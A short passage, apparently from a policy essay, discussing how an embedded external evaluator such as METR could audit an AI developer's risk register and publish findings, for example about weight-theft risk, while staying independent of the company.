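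The comparison with bank examiners is only partly apt because they usually work for a public authority with legal powers, whereas METR needs the company's permission to get in. An evaluator that could lose its access has a reason to soften its criticism. A developer could reduce this worry by agreeing to a fixed term and promising to explain publicly any decision to end the arrangement early.

An embedded evaluator could read every entry in the register, compare it with the test records and follow up on the action plan. It could then publish something like this about R2: "The risk of theft is above the company's limit. The chief executive has accepted this until the new servers are ready in June. The work is two months late." Readers would learn that the company had missed its own deadline, but the statement would give a thief little help in reaching the weights. If the company insisted on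 a redaction, the evaluator could state what kind of information was missing and whether its conclusion depended on that information.
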